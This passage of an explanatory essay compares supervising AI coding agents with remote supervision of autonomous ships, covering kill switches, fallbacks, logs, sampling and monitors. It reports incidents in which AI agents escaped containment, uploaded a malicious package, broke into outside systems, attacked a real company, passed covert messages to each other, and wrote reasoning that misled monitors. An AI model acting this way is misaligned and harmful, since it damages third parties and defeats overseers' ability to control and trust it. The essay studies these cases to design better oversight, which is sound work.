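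Independence from the rest of the team may help too. In ten further tasks, teams wrote proposals for consulting clients, some of whom wanted help with unethical projects such as evading sanctions. An Opus 4.1 team with an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation scored higher on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent. The master's authority to overrule the shipping company serves a similar purpose.

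These leads were AI agents, and no human supervised the teams, so the results do not show how well a person would do the job. A person reads far more slowly than an agent and could not inspect every file. An AI lead could do the continuous checking for the engineer, but it cannot pay compensation or lose a licence, so a company would still need to name a human who is accountable for the result. Srinivasan and colleagues also used only Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and arrangement in the two software tasks.

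### A stop command outside the agents' reach

The MASS Code calls for an override that is independent of the system it stops, and OpenAI has built one for AI research jobs. It is one of the safeguards around OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt the job. Output also stops if the central system fails.

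日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains that OpenAI's stop takes effect in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into a particular program. The 35-second delay comes from permissions that the system stores temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

An incident two months earlier shows why a tested override matters. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its environment's restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran on for about two and a half hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. If that caused the delay, giving each supervisor fewer jobs would not have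 helped, because somebody was already investigating.

Stopping a whole fleet is safer with agents than with ships. An engineer who sees files disappearing, and does not know which of twenty agents is responsible, can stop all of them and lose some work. An operator who stopped twenty ships without checking where they were could cause several accidents. Commanding the wrong machine, which caused at least one grounding in Arholm's simulator, is therefore less dangerous with agents, as long as the command is to stop.

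However, stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Fifteen computers had installed the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded, and halting the model afterwards would not have removed it from them. An agent may also have started a program on another server that keeps running after the model stops. An override has to revoke the agent's passwords and stop the programs it launched, which takes more preparation than adding a stop button.

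### When nobody is watching

A ship usually loses its supervisor because a communications link fails, while a coding agent is more likely to lose its supervisor because the engineer goes to lunch or is busy with another agent's problem. The engineer's absence doesn't set off an alarm because the connection still works, so the agent needs a rule based on whether a person has responded.

OpenAI's monitoring system stops a flagged process if staff cannot clear the alert within 30 minutes, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The company chooses this deadline, whereas the response deadline in the AUTOSHIP test depends on conditions at sea. It can therefore set a shorter deadline for an agent with access to payments than for one that formats text.

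Stopping is a good fallback for most coding work, because files stay as they are when an agent stops, whereas a stopped ship can drift onto rocks. But some tasks are dangerous to stop partway through, as a ship's passage through a narrow channel is. Suppose an agent moving customer records has temporarily switched off the login check to copy them faster. If the agent stops then because the engineer is absent, anyone can read the records until the engineer returns. The right fallback is to restore the login check and then stop. A better plan would leave the check on, or have separate software switch it back on after ten minutes even if the agent had failed.

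An agent also needs a permitted way to give up. In the fourth of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. A ship's designer would call this a missing fallback state. The agent should have been able to end the run by reporting that it could not finish, and the company should not rate such a report below a reckless success.

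The fallback practice therefore carries over well to AI agents, but so does its problem with recovery. If all twenty agents stop while the engineer is away and each takes five minutes to check, the engineer won't get to the last one until 95 minutes after starting, and will be tempted to restart them all without checking.

### Logs that last longer than a month

Under the MASS Code, a centre should keep its logs for at least 30 days. That would have been too short for Anthropic, which did not find the January 2026 incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 until August. Damage by an agent can go unnoticed for much longer than a collision, since a stolen password or a weakness in a program gives no obvious sign.

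Complete records must also include runs that seemed harmless. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the models could have reached the internet, but it missed a set with the same fault. Staff found that set while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The later search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

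Investigators can do more with an agent's log than with most accident records. Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changed the evidence they saw, and found that clues about authorisation affected Opus 4.7. After a ship collision, investigators can rerun the navigation software in a simulator, but they have to reconstruct the weather and the other vessel's movements from incomplete data.

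The agent's written reasoning is a less dependable part of the log. In July, Anthropic reported, based on what the models had written, that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. In September, the company withdrew this explanation and concluded that the reasoning had been biased in favour of continuing the task. Agents therefore need stricter logging than ships. The log should record actions from outside the agent, be stored where the agent cannot edit it, and be kept long enough for supervisors to find a slow failure.

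### Actions that take seconds

An agent can delete a database in two seconds, and no human can meet the test $T_{MR} \leq T_{DL}$ with a deadline that short, even when watching only one agent. If stopping the agents takes 35 seconds, an agent that takes one action a second can take 35 more actions first, and all twenty together can take 700.

This weakens the comparison with a remote operator who notices a danger and takes over, and it strengthens the case for deciding in advance what agents may do without human involvement. Agents also allow precautions that a moving ship does not. To give a person enough time to step in, a company can hold every payment for an hour, keep a copy of each deleted file for a month, or let an agent work on a copy of the program until someone accepts the changes.

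Software can also check an action before it takes effect. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding tool Codex to switch on a function that refers potentially dangerous actions back to the user. Anthropic tested its safeguards on three of its incidents. The filter that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of them, and newer monitors that block actions in real time caught such behaviour reliably. Such filters reduce the number of requests the engineer gets, but the engineer depends on the software to select the right ones, as a shore operator depends on software to select the right alerts.

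### Ten thousand agents

OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If one person gave each agent one of MUNIN's ten-minute visits, a single round would take 69 days without sleep. At this scale, a supervisor can inspect only a sample and the ratio of machines to people means little, which weakens the comparison with ships.

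Sampling works well for some errors and badly for others. If a person checks a random fraction $f$ of the runs and $k$ of them contain the same error, the chance of finding it at least once is

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

A supervisor who checks a random 1% of runs has a 63% chance of finding an error that occurs in 100 runs, but only a 1% chance of finding one that occurs in a single run. A single run was enough to put a malicious package on PyPI. The supervisor therefore also has to review every action that could do serious harm, however many agents there are.

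More machines also mean more ways for them to affect each other. During a security test at OpenAI in July 2026, agents that were supposed to be separate left messages for each other on an internal service for storing software, and also reached the internet through it. Two cargo ships can block the same waiting area, but they are unlikely to find a hidden way to communicate. An engineer who counts twenty separate agents should check whether they share a folder, account or service that could connect them.

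### One model behind every agent

Ships that run the same software can have the same fault. This problem is more severe for agents that run on the same model, because the model makes nearly all their decisions, including how to interpret the instructions. In Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs of one exercise all attacked the same real company. If the four runs had given matching reports, their agreement would have given a supervisor little extra reason to believe any of them.

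The same problem affects automatic checking. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 1% of its tasks. If a checker misses one error in ten, serious errors remain in 0.1% of all tasks. If the checker runs on the same model and misses eight in ten because it shares the agent's misunderstanding, they remain in 0.8%. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, reviews by other agents on the same model did not reliably bring the teams back to the standard of a single agent, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

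Because AI agents can share the same errors, they need stricter precautions than ships. A company can update a few agents first, as an owner can with ships, but it can also check important work with a different model and with ordinary tests that involve no model. Independent checking also costs money, so a company might be tempted to let the model doing the work monitor itself. eWeek reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed during development.

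### Reports that persuade

The most serious weakness in the comparison is that an AI agent writes explanations of its work, and these can mislead the operator into thinking nothing is wrong. A ship's display can be out of date and its software can mistake a boat for waves, but ship systems don't produce explanations of this kind. The difference matters because the ship rules are based on the assumption that accurate and timely information will let the operator judge how well the automation is doing.

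During the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These monitors would have caught the other two incidents but missed this one, because the reasoning persuaded them that no real harm was happening. An engineer with twenty summaries to read in an hour might well have accepted the same explanation.

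The model's written reasoning may have differed from whatever drove its behaviour, but Anthropic's measurements of its internal activity only weakly suggested this. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. But an agent can mislead a supervisor without plotting against anyone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four incidents. None of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task.

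Anthropic also considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Those figures come from a scenario designed to provoke the problem and do not measure the risk in everyday coding.

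For ships, it is mainly the override that needs to be independent of the system being supervised, but for agents the supervisor's information does too. If an agent reports that it moved all the customer records and contacted no outside system, the engineer can have separate software count the records in both databases and list the network connections. A persuasive summary from the agent cannot change the results, and the engineer can read them quickly, even for twenty agents.
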